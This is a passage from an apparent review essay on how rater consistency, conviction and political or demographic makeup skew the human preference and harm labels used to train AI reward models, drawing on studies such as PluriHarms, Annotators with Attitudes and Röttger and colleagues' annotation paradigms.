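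In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have given both scores on the same occasion. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model, and these could be identical. In one case, a rater thanked the model for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned "useful tips on better investing your money". It seems more likely that two copies of this reply appeared together than that the rater had the same conversation twice. Someone who scores identical texts 100 and 50 on one screen may have moved only one slider carefully. That would be a problem with attention or the interface, and weak evidence about whether the person has opinions.

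Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers on the slider so that earlier scores would not influence later ones, which also meant that raters could not deliberately repeat a score. They acknowledge that scoring on such a scale is more demanding than ranking answers and adds some noise within each person's ratings. A rater could therefore give scores 15 points apart without having changed their opinion.

### Dropping unstable raters raises harm scores

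Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers do more than add noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Across raters, inconsistency had a strong negative correlation with average harm score (−0.65).

Dropping the unstable raters would therefore raise the average harm score as well as reduce the noise, and a model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. The same result can support both sides of the debate. Consistent raters may have firm opinions that push harm scores up, as those who worry about very certain raters would predict, or inconsistent raters may be answering without opinions and pulling the scores down. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how harmful the prompts really are.

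Random answers could explain a little of the gap. Random scores between 0 and 100 average 50, so they pull a rater's average toward 50. If an average prompt deserves 65, a rater who answered entirely at random would average 15 points too low. A 13-point gap would therefore require nearly all of the inconsistent raters' answers to be random. But PluriHarms raters were clearly paying attention, since they gave an average of 92 to three obviously harmful test prompts and 7 to three obviously harmless ones. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as more permissive opinions or the way Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency.

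PluriHarms raters saw each prompt only once, so this part of the analysis couldn't use repeated items. The researchers instead had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept a label only if all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores, chosen at random

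A ratio well below 1 means a rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This interpretation is doubtful because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless questions to dangerous requests. Suppose two raters' scores both have a standard deviation of 30 across all prompts. One rater gives high scores to almost anything that mentions self-harm, so the standard deviation within that theme is 15 and the ratio is 15²/30² = 0.25. The other separates prevention questions from requests for methods, so the standard deviation within the theme is 30 and the ratio is 1. The second rater looks inconsistent but may hold the more considered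 view. If judging by topic also leads people to give higher scores, it would help explain why "consistent" raters found more harm.

Another difficulty is that raters who score everything between 95 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart, so they pass the simple consistency tests automatically. The inconsistency ratio partly corrects for this because it compares each rater's variation with the overall spread of their scores. It doesn't correct for raters who give 100 to everything within the more alarming themes but use the whole scale elsewhere. Those identical scores lower their ratio and raise their average. Ghafouri and colleagues don't test how much of the −0.65 correlation is due to this ceiling. Scores clustered near 0 could have the opposite effect, so the net result is unclear.

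The researchers also overstate the effect of filtering. They write that removing inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

They also report that this filtering "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts". To test this, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above or below 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% matches only the sum of these two figures, so dropping inconsistent raters appears to change 11.3% of verdicts. Some of those changes may be due to chance,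 since PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts and the researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random.

Even a 6.6-point shift is more than twice the 3-point skew in the earlier example, so developers who filter for consistency should check which way the filtering moves their results.

### Consistency is not conviction

These findings support the view that firm opinions are the signal only if consistent raters are the ones with firm opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues can't show that they are, because they measured neither conviction nor stated confidence. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but may have no view on the subject. The researchers themselves call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating. They also tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from raters' age, education, politics,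 religiosity and psychological traits, but these explained almost nothing.

A study of moral choices suggests that consistency may not be strictly necessary either. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many elderly dependants they had, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session repeated six comparisons twice, with the patients and their details in a different order.

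The 52 people who answered enough questions chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the three easy comparisons, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get the more frequent result about 59% of the time, so most of these people were not answering at random, though only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

The changes were concentrated in close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature and, from those weights, how far apart that person considered the two patients. The further apart the patients were, the more stable the answers to the controversial comparisons (a correlation of 0.43). A person might firmly believe that long waits and dependants should both count, but waver when the two conflict. Boerstler and colleagues also point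 out that someone may be indifferent between two patients. Such a person could choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday and still have stable values.

They also found, less reassuringly, that people resembled themselves across sessions only slightly more than they resembled others. They trained a separate statistical model on each participant's data from each session and compared the models' predictions. Predictions for the same person in different sessions matched on 80% of possible comparisons, while predictions for different people matched on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from imperfect modelling, since predictions for a simulated rater who followed fixed rules matched on only 89%.

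These choices resemble preference data more than Converse's surveys do, because participants compared two concrete options and the question was moral. But the sample was small, nobody had a stake in the outcome, and choosing between kidney patients differs from choosing between answers about immigration. Raters can be quite stable when the task is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged the form and meaning of pairs of model answers on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

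### Inattention and better noise models

Unstable ratings may simply come from careless raters, in which case developers need better quality control rather than a theory of opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. This is a reasonable defence of the PluriHarms results, because Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three checks. But three checks can't rule out brief lapses over 150 prompts, and the researchers' own "measurement artifacts" include answers that a rater probably didn't read.

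The kidney study is better evidence against carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check, and people still changed their answers. In one comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, whereas careless raters would more likely have been quick to give an unusual answer.

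In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. People may also forget unfamiliar text quickly. According to Wu, people in an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes noticed between 33% and 50% of swaps. The comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people are better at keeping track of opinions they already hold.

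Another objection is that developers can handle unstable ratings with better statistics, such as by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that one noise model can't replace their four types, because a rating with no information calls for different treatment from one that depends on wording. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction. A term for each rater's leniency would capture the 13-point gap, but it wouldn't show whether the lenient or the strict raters were right.

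Repeating items is relatively inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a project with 10,000 ratings would add 500 ratings, or $250 at 50 cents each. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. To learn about contested content, a developer would need to draw many of those repeats from moral and political prompts, which were mostly absent from the 44 PRISM cases.

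### Whether unstable answers harm training

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves reward models. In theory, pure non-attitudes (answers with no real opinion behind them) make a preference look weaker in the data but don't reverse it, as with random slips.

Wu's training experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate a fair number of random answers. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from a public preference dataset, then trained two reward models on the data. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. A random answer is wrong only half the time, so it would take roughly twice as many random answers to do the same damage, or about a third of the data for the smaller model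 and two-thirds for the larger. Developers might not notice the damage at first, because swapping 10% of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points.

Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Since people waver most on close calls, Wu argues that unstable answers do more harm than random noise. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted pairs, and a wavering rater would get about half of them right, so unstable answers would do less damage than the experiment suggests.

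Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues trained a reward model on consistent raters alone. A developer could compare such a model with one trained on all raters, but would need human judgments to test them against. For harm ratings, which model scores better could depend on whether those judgments came from the stricter, more consistent raters or from the more lenient ones.

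## The view that who the raters are matters more than how sure they are

A pool of raters can skew preference data even if none of its members is certain of anything. Suppose left-leaning raters give an answer that argues for lower immigration an average harm score of 60 out of 100, right-leaning raters give it 40, and everyone calls their score a guess. A balanced pool averages 50. If two-thirds of the raters lean left, the average rises to about 53, roughly the same shift as when one rater in five scored the answer 15 points too high. For a pool made up of these two groups:

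shift = (share of left-leaning raters − 1/2) × gap between the two groups' averages

Comparisons work the same way. If left-leaning raters choose answer B 60% of the time and right-leaning raters choose it 40% of the time, a pool with two left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one chooses B 53% of the time. The reward model then learns to score B 0.13 higher than the other answer, whereas it would learn no difference from a balanced pool.

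People who hold the third position therefore worry more about the makeup of the pool than about anyone's certainty. The makeup skews the data only if the pool leans one way and the groups rate differently. Many pools do lean. In *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), one pool that labelled American news text was 46% Democrat and 21% Republican, and another was 44% left-leaning and 27% right-leaning. The gap between groups' ratings ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on what the raters are judging.

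### Attitudes and ratings of toxic language

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found the largest gaps between raters in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts: five anti-Black posts, five harmless posts in African American English, and five posts containing swearing. The raters then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of "racist beliefs" that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

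The table shows how strongly some of these traits correlated with ratings of racism. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between raters that the trait accounts for.

| Posts | Rater's trait | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |
| Anti-Black | Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Anti-Black | Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | 22% |
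| Anti-Black | Conservative politics | −0.44 | 19% |
| African American English | Racist beliefs | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| African American English | Conservative politics | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.6% |

For anti-Black posts, these links are much stronger than those between dogmatism and information search (1.2%) or between confidence and fact-checking error (about 4%). Specific attitudes also predicted the ratings better than politics did. Race itself mattered little. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white raters, and the two groups did not differ detectably in their ratings of racism.

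These correlations probably overstate how much politics affects a single label. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removes some of the noise. They also asked for personal opinions without defining toxicity, which left more room for attitudes to influence the ratings than a detailed guideline would. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how developers collect labels. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, but political leaning had no significant link with the ratings of those posts. It was significantly linked to ratings of posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more racist and more offensive.

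Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, found a political gap in the opposite direction. They asked 109 US crowd workers to judge whether tweets sent to seven public figures were misogynistic hate speech. Right-leaning workers tagged 41.5% as hate speech and left-leaning workers tagged 28.9%. By the formula above, a pool with two left-leaning workers for every right-leaning one would tag about 2 percentage points fewer tweets than a balanced pool.

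The researchers also compared the workers' labels with "expert" labels that three of the researchers had agreed on. Left-leaning workers matched these 70.3% of the time, right-leaning workers 62.6% and centrists 57.5%. Much of this gap may come from how readily people used the hate speech label rather than from skill. The experts judged that 90 of the 140 tweets were not hate speech, so someone who never used the label would have scored about 64%, higher than the average centrist or right-leaning worker.

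Two other traits predicted lower agreement with the experts. One was "moral integrity", the wish to make one's actions match one's moral principles (a correlation of −0.61), and the other was benevolent sexism, the belief that women need protection (−0.47). Workers who scored higher on either trait also tagged more tweets as hate speech. Moral integrity is the closest trait to conviction that Hettiachchi and colleagues measured, and they suggest that workers had to suppress their own values to give the expected answers. But that explanation is shaky, because another part of the same questionnaire, which measures how closely people identify with moral values, correlated positively with agreement (0.38). In separate interviews with nine workers, most said they put the task's instructions above their own values, largely because a client can refuse to pay for work it dislikes.

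### Judging what a text means

The gaps between groups are much smaller when raters judge what a text means rather than whether it is harmful. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) had 398 raters judge whether statements from news articles agreed that global warming is a serious concern. They collected eight labels for each of 2,050 statements. They expected people who doubt global warming to find the statements exaggerated and so choose "agree" more often. Republicans did choose it more often, but only by a factor of 1.05, and women chose it more often than other raters by a factor of 1.04.

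About 38% of the statements ended up labeled "agree", and 1.05 times 38% is about 40%, a gap of 2 percentage points. With that gap, a pool of raters that leaned two to one would shift the share of "agree" labels by about a third of a point.

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, ran the most careful test. In a preregistered experiment, about 2,000 Dutch people read sentences about political parties and said whether each party was for or against a policy or had taken no position. The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 2,000 Americans, without preregistering it again. Some sentences were explicit, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as one in which Republicans say many immigrants are crossing the border. Half the participants saw the party's name and half saw an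 X.

People's distance from a party on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) had almost no effect on how accurately they read it, although the researchers had expected them to misread distant parties. In the Netherlands, each extra point of distance raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.2 percentage points, so even ten points would raise it by only 2 percentage points, when the researchers had expected it to fall. The researchers also found no evidence of bias when they used people's votes or their own position on the issue as the measure.

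Results for vague sentences were mixed. Under the strict definition, in which a vague sentence contains no position, Dutch people far from a party did about 10 percentage points better than people close to it. Under a looser definition the researchers added later, Americans far from a party did about 5 points worse. Van der Velden and colleagues conclude that raters' politics matter mainly when a text leaves gaps to fill, and they warn that a team from one end of the political spectrum could produce skewed labels.

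Other research on political texts and images is mixed. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), a political science article, reports that labels differed significantly by raters' gender and political identity on a range of tasks, using American images and Dutch text. In *MBIC* (2021), a dataset about media bias, raters with similar politics agreed with each other more, especially liberals. But in an experiment in *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), liberals and conservatives both rated left-leaning articles as slightly more biased, and an article's politics made little or no difference to the ratings. This may be because the researchers had not chosen articles about strongly ideological issues.

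A rater who compares two answers about immigration has to work out what each one says and then decide which is better. The climate labels and the party sentences resemble the first task, where politics seems to matter little. The second is closer to rating harm, so the toxicity research is probably the better guide to preference data on contested content. None of these experiments asked people to choose between two model answers.

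### How much group membership explains

Most disagreement between raters is between individuals within the same group. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, education and political leaning together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research on toxicity ratings from 50 countries, which varied more between individuals than between countries.

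Another way to measure the influence of groups is to test whether knowing a rater's group helps a model predict that rater's labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) describes such a test, and Xu and Jurgens cite it as evidence that the gains may be limited. The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, conservatives may give anti-Black posts lower scores on average, but many conservatives give them higher scores than many liberals.

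*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) is the broadest analysis, covering four datasets of harmful language. Its statistical model gave every rater and every text a separate baseline, since some people give high scores to everything and some texts are worse than others. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic, including age, gender, race and (where recorded) politics, had a clear effect of its own. This doesn't prove that the effects are zero, because the model was designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero.

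In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. "Care", or how much someone values protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only personal trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. A developer who hires a second pool with the same mix of ages, countries and genders should therefore expect some of its patterns to differ from the first pool's.

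In the fourth dataset, only two rater characteristics had clear effects of their own in all three samples, and both were opinions about the particular comment: whether the rater was fine with seeing it and whether it should be removed. This is not surprising, because both questions are very close to asking whether the comment is toxic. Still, it fits the pattern in Sap and colleagues' work, where attitudes towards the subject predicted ratings better than broad politics did. Group differences also depend on the subject. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), they seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

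These findings weaken the claim that a rater's group determines their labels, but they do not rule out skewed data. A group difference that explains 4% of the variation between individual raters is easy to miss in any one rating, but it still shifts the average of a pool in which one group is overrepresented.

### Opposed groups can cancel out

A political gap can also disappear from a dataset's averages while still affecting every item in it. Suppose left-leaning raters give one comment a toxicity score of 80 and another 20, and right-leaning raters do the reverse. Both groups average 50 across the two comments, so comparing their averages shows no difference. But if the pool has two left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one, the first comment scores 60 and the second 40, while a balanced pool would give each 50. A model trained on the unbalanced pool's scores would learn that the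 first comment is more toxic.

Maurer and colleagues may have found a much smaller effect of politics than Sap and colleagues did because opposite effects offset each other. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives gave lower scores to anti-Black posts and, in the second experiment, higher scores to posts in African American English. A dataset that mixes both kinds of post could show almost no overall effect. Maurer and colleagues did look for effects that depend on a text's wording, but counts of hateful words may not capture whom a comment attacks.

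Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, designed a measure to deal with this problem. For each comment, they calculate how far the ratings split into separate clusters, from 0 (a single peak) to 1 (completely split). They do this for the members of one group, such as conservatives, and for randomly chosen raters in groups of the same sizes. Then they average each result over all the comments on which raters split and compare the two averages:

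score for a group = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

Here P_group is the average split within the group, and P_random is the average split among the randomly chosen raters. The calculation starts with individual comments, so opposite disagreements on different comments do not cancel out.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the measure to four datasets. On a set of social media comments labelled for toxicity, the score rose with how important religion was to the rater: −0.080 for "not important", −0.015 for "not very", 0.021 for "somewhat" and 0.049 for "very". They conclude that very religious raters agree with each other and disagree with everyone else, while non-religious raters disagree among themselves. They describe this as raters becoming more polarized as their opinions grow more extreme.

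But the researchers' formula implies the opposite of their written explanation. A positive score means that P_group is larger than P_random, so the group's members disagree with each other more than random raters do. Unless the published formula contains an error, the very religious raters are the more divided ones. The steady trend holds under either reading, though the scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1.

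The results for politics do not suggest that extremity matters. Liberals scored −0.029, independents −0.016 and conservatives 0.033. If strong views on either side had the same effect, liberals and conservatives should resemble each other and differ from independents, but independents fall between them. However, the dataset records only which side people are on, so a mild conservative counts the same as a strong one. It also has only five ratings per comment, but the researchers' tests suggest the measure becomes stable at about 20.

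Two of the four datasets are closer to preference data, because people rated conversations with an AI chatbot. Raters' ethnicity was linked to splits over whether these conversations were racist, but most conversations produced no split. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos think this is because developers had already trained the chatbots to avoid racist speech.

### Direction and strength

A political view has a direction (left or right) and a strength (mild or strong). Most of the research above records only the direction, so it cannot show whether everyone on one side rates differently or only those with strong views do.

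The table shows two hypothetical cases where raters score the harm of an answer that argues for lower immigration. On each side of the issue, half the raters have mild views and half have strong ones.

| Raters | World 1: only direction matters | World 2: only strong raters differ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, mild | 60 | 50 |
| Left, strong | 60 | 70 |
| Right, mild | 40 | 50 |
| Right, strong | 40 | 30 |
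| Average of the left | 60 | 60 |
| Average of the right | 40 | 40 |

A researcher who records only the direction of raters' views finds a gap of 20 points in both worlds. If the pool leans two to one to the left, its average is also the same in both, at about 53. But the two worlds need different remedies, because removing everyone with strong views leaves the average at 53 in World 1 and brings it back to 50 in World 2.

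Recording only strength would not help either. With equal numbers on each side, strong and mild raters both average 50 in both worlds, so strength appears to make no difference.

An apparent political gap between raters can also come entirely from how strongly they hold their views. Suppose raters with strong views score an answer 70 and those with mild views score it 50, whatever their politics. If 75% of the left but only 25% of the right hold strong views, the left averages 65 and the right averages 55. The problem is realistic, since conservative workers in the earlier fact-checking data also reported more confidence.

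To separate these explanations, a researcher needs both pieces of information about every rater, and can then fit:

score = a + b × direction + c × strength + d × direction × strength

Direction is 1 for the left and −1 for the right, and strength is 0 for mild views and 1 for strong ones. In all three cases, a is 50. Each case has one nonzero effect: b is 10 in World 1, d is 20 in World 2, and c is 20 in the third case. People who think that who the raters are matters most expect a large b, while those who worry about very certain raters expect a large c or d.

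None of the studies above reports all three effects. The distance measure that van der Velden and colleagues used mixes direction with strength. If a party sits at 8 on their scale, a moderate at 6 and someone on the far right at 10 are both 2 points away. The attitude scales that Sap and colleagues used have a similar problem. They place people who strongly reject racist beliefs at one end and people who strongly hold them at the other, so a correlation with the scale does not show whether people near the ends cause most of the effect.

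A few findings do concern strength. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, the gap between older and younger raters widened towards both ends of the political spectrum. Older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, and older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals. Strength therefore seems to affect scores there, but in opposite directions on the two sides, as in World 2. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news articles, also records how far raters lean. Those who placed themselves on the extreme right called articles partisan less often, but this is a simple comparison of percentages for one group.

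The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), which Hettiachchi and colleagues describe. Crowd workers labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated, and those with strong opinions gave biased labels, even if they were experienced. This supports the view that strength of opinion matters in a task quite close to judging whether a model's answer is fair.

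In the misogyny study, centrists agreed with the experts least. This is evidence against a simple version of that view, in which people far from the political centre are the worst raters. There were only 23 centrists, though, and a centrist can still have strong convictions about sexism.

Existing data might allow a better test. Luo and colleagues asked their raters for their party and their opinions on a series of questions about global warming. If those answers show how strongly each person holds a view, someone could estimate all three effects for climate labels without hiring new raters.

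## What counts as skew when there is no agreed right answer

Whether a rater's score is skewed, and by how much, depends on which score counts as right. Suppose a rater scores an answer that argues for lower immigration at 90 out of 100 for harm. The skew is 40 points if the right score is an expert's label of 50, and 20 points if it is the average of 70 that people in the country where the model will operate would give. There is no skew if the right score is the rater's own usual one, because the rater has given this answer 90 every time it has come up.

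Skew is the average, over all raters, of the score they gave minus the right score, so one rater's deviation is not skew by itself. If half the pool always gives 90 and the other half averages 70, the pool averages 80, and the skew is 80 minus the right score.

| Standard | Right score | Deviation of the rater who gives 90 | Skew of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's label | 50 | +40 | +30 |
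| The views of a stated population | 70 on average | +20 | +10 |
| The rater's own stable view | 90 for this rater | 0 | 0, if the other raters also give their stable views |
| The judgment people would reach after reflection | Unknown (say 60) | +30 | +20 |

The three positions on very certain raters conflict partly because their supporters use different standards. Draws and colleagues compared raters with professional fact-checkers, Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters with themselves, and people who worry about the makeup of the pool compare it with a balanced one. A confident worker who misjudges a political statement may misjudge it the same way every time, and so disagree with the fact-checkers while being perfectly consistent. Dropping the less consistent PluriHarms raters removes unreliable answers but raises harm scores, and that rise is itself a skew if the full pool represented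 the population.

Agreeing on a standard would settle what evidence is needed to show skew, but it would not end the dispute, because people would still have to find out whether very certain raters lean the same way.

### When experts disagree

An expert's label is a sensible standard for a claim that someone can check, such as a statistic about asylum seekers. Researchers who use expert labels this way, as they did in the fact-checking and misogyny studies, assume that a right answer exists and that experts find it more reliably than raters do.

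*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree with each other. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health on eight criteria, each with a five-point scale. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers concerning hallucinations and suicide.

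Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities and were not simply careless. One focused on whether an answer could hurt someone, another on whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third on whether the answer suited the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of such scores matches no expert's actual judgment. Three people are too few to show how often experts disagree like this. But if the expert label of 50 in the example were an average of 20, 50 and 80, the rater's 90 would be only 10 points from one expert's score.

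### Which population, and which question

Xu and colleagues want developers to choose a target population and recruit raters who reflect it. They regard the spread of views as valuable in itself, as long as it doesn't come from errors such as misclicks. By this standard the right result is a whole distribution, and its average can mislead. A population average of 70 could mean that almost everyone says about 70, or that half say 50 and half say 90, in which case a rater who says 90 is typical.

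Someone still has to choose which population to average. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people who used social media more, or had encountered more abuse online, tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. A developer who wants to represent a chatbot's users may therefore need a different average from one who wants to represent all adults. A population average also can't reveal a mistake that the whole population shares, such as the fact-checking workers' tendency to rate statements as truer than they were.

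The result also depends on what the raters have to decide. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians mark answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. For 85 prompts (79%), a majority of raters accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard at least one answer that most raters accepted.

Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern, so the study gives little evidence of hidden agreement on particular answers. But it shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between A and B can't record. A rater who always chooses the answer in favour of higher immigration may find the other one acceptable too.

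### A stable view can still be wrong

Using a rater's own stable view as the standard avoids having to decide who is right. It assumes that the rater held a view before the task and will still hold it afterwards. But by this standard, a consistent rater can never be wrong. If the rater gives 90 because of a prejudice, or misreads the answer in the same way each time, the deviation is still zero.

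The rating task may also create the rater's view. Wu cites earlier swap experiments with lasting effects. In one, researchers secretly reversed people's political answers, which shifted how those people intended to vote. In another, researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swapped choices carried over into later ones. A rater who gives the same answer twice may therefore be repeating a view they picked up while rating.

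### What people would think after reflection

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preferences come from people's values and reasons, and some preferences are unacceptable. Standard decision theory explains how to satisfy preferences, but not which ones are worth satisfying. The paper suggests aligning models, where possible, with the preferences people hold after learning and reflecting.

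*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a collective version, in which the target is the agreement the affected people would reach under ideal conditions. AI systems would approximate that agreement with the time and computing power they have. The aim is to stop any one party from imposing its view on the others.

Both proposals assume that reflection would bring a rater to a definite judgment and that a developer can find out what it is. The 60 in the table is a guess because nobody can look up a reflected judgment. After considering the other side's reasons, the rater might drop to 60, or stay at 90 and have better arguments for it. Dogmatic people looked for less evidence in the dot experiments, so their first answers may be further from their reflected ones, but those experiments did not test moral questions.

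*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes one attempt to build reflection into rating. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The rater works through what the landlord wants, who would be harmed if the model helped, and whether it should help, refuse or suggest a lawful alternative, rather than ranking finished replies. On average, a map of these choices contains 173 decisions and 394 possible replies.

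A language model writes the questions and options, following guidance the researchers developed with one alignment researcher. Raters can see which assumptions lead to each reply, but they reflect mainly on considerations someone else selected. Different questions and options could lead the same rater to a different judgment.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether a rater's conviction is an error also depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "prescriptive" labelling, in which raters apply a written rule whatever they think of it, from "descriptive" labelling, in which they give their own view.

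Suppose the guidelines state that arguing for a lawful policy is not harmful in itself. A rater who gives the immigration answer 90 because they believe turning refugees away is wrong has misapplied the rule, and the developer should correct the score. But if the developer asked "How harmful do you personally find this answer?", the same 90 may be the information the developer wanted, and correcting it would remove that information.

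Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often pairs of raters in each group agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
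| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own views, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that people fall back on their own opinions when the rules are thin. A developer who asks raters to pick the "less harmful" answer and adds a sentence of definition is therefore probably still collecting opinions.

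The experiment shows that detailed rules make raters agree, but not that the rules are right, since people can apply a bad rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues also didn't measure conviction, so they can't show whether raters with strong views followed the guidelines as well as others.

Even detailed rules don't settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a general principle doesn't determine which features of a case matter or how to weigh that principle against others. So two raters can accept the same principle and reasonably judge the same case differently.

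Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much discretion raters have. They took 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and respecting privacy, and had the language model GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle supported. In 15–20% of the pairs in two preference datasets, at least two principles supported opposite answers. The rater then has to decide which principle takes priority. Someone with a strong conviction about free speech might put it first every time without breaking any rule.

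When the principles did not conflict, human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such labels "arbitrary", which seems too strong. The principles came from a later project, so the raters had not been following them, and Anthropic had mostly let its raters decide what "harmless" meant. GPT-4o, which judged which answer each principle favored, may also have misread some principles. Its own choices between answers went against the principles in fewer than 1% of cases, but since it had also interpreted the principles, this mainly shows that its judgments were consistent.

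According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't record which guideline led to which label. Without that record, a developer who later finds a score of 90 can't tell whether it came from a rule, a gap in the rules or the rater's own view.

### One word, several meanings

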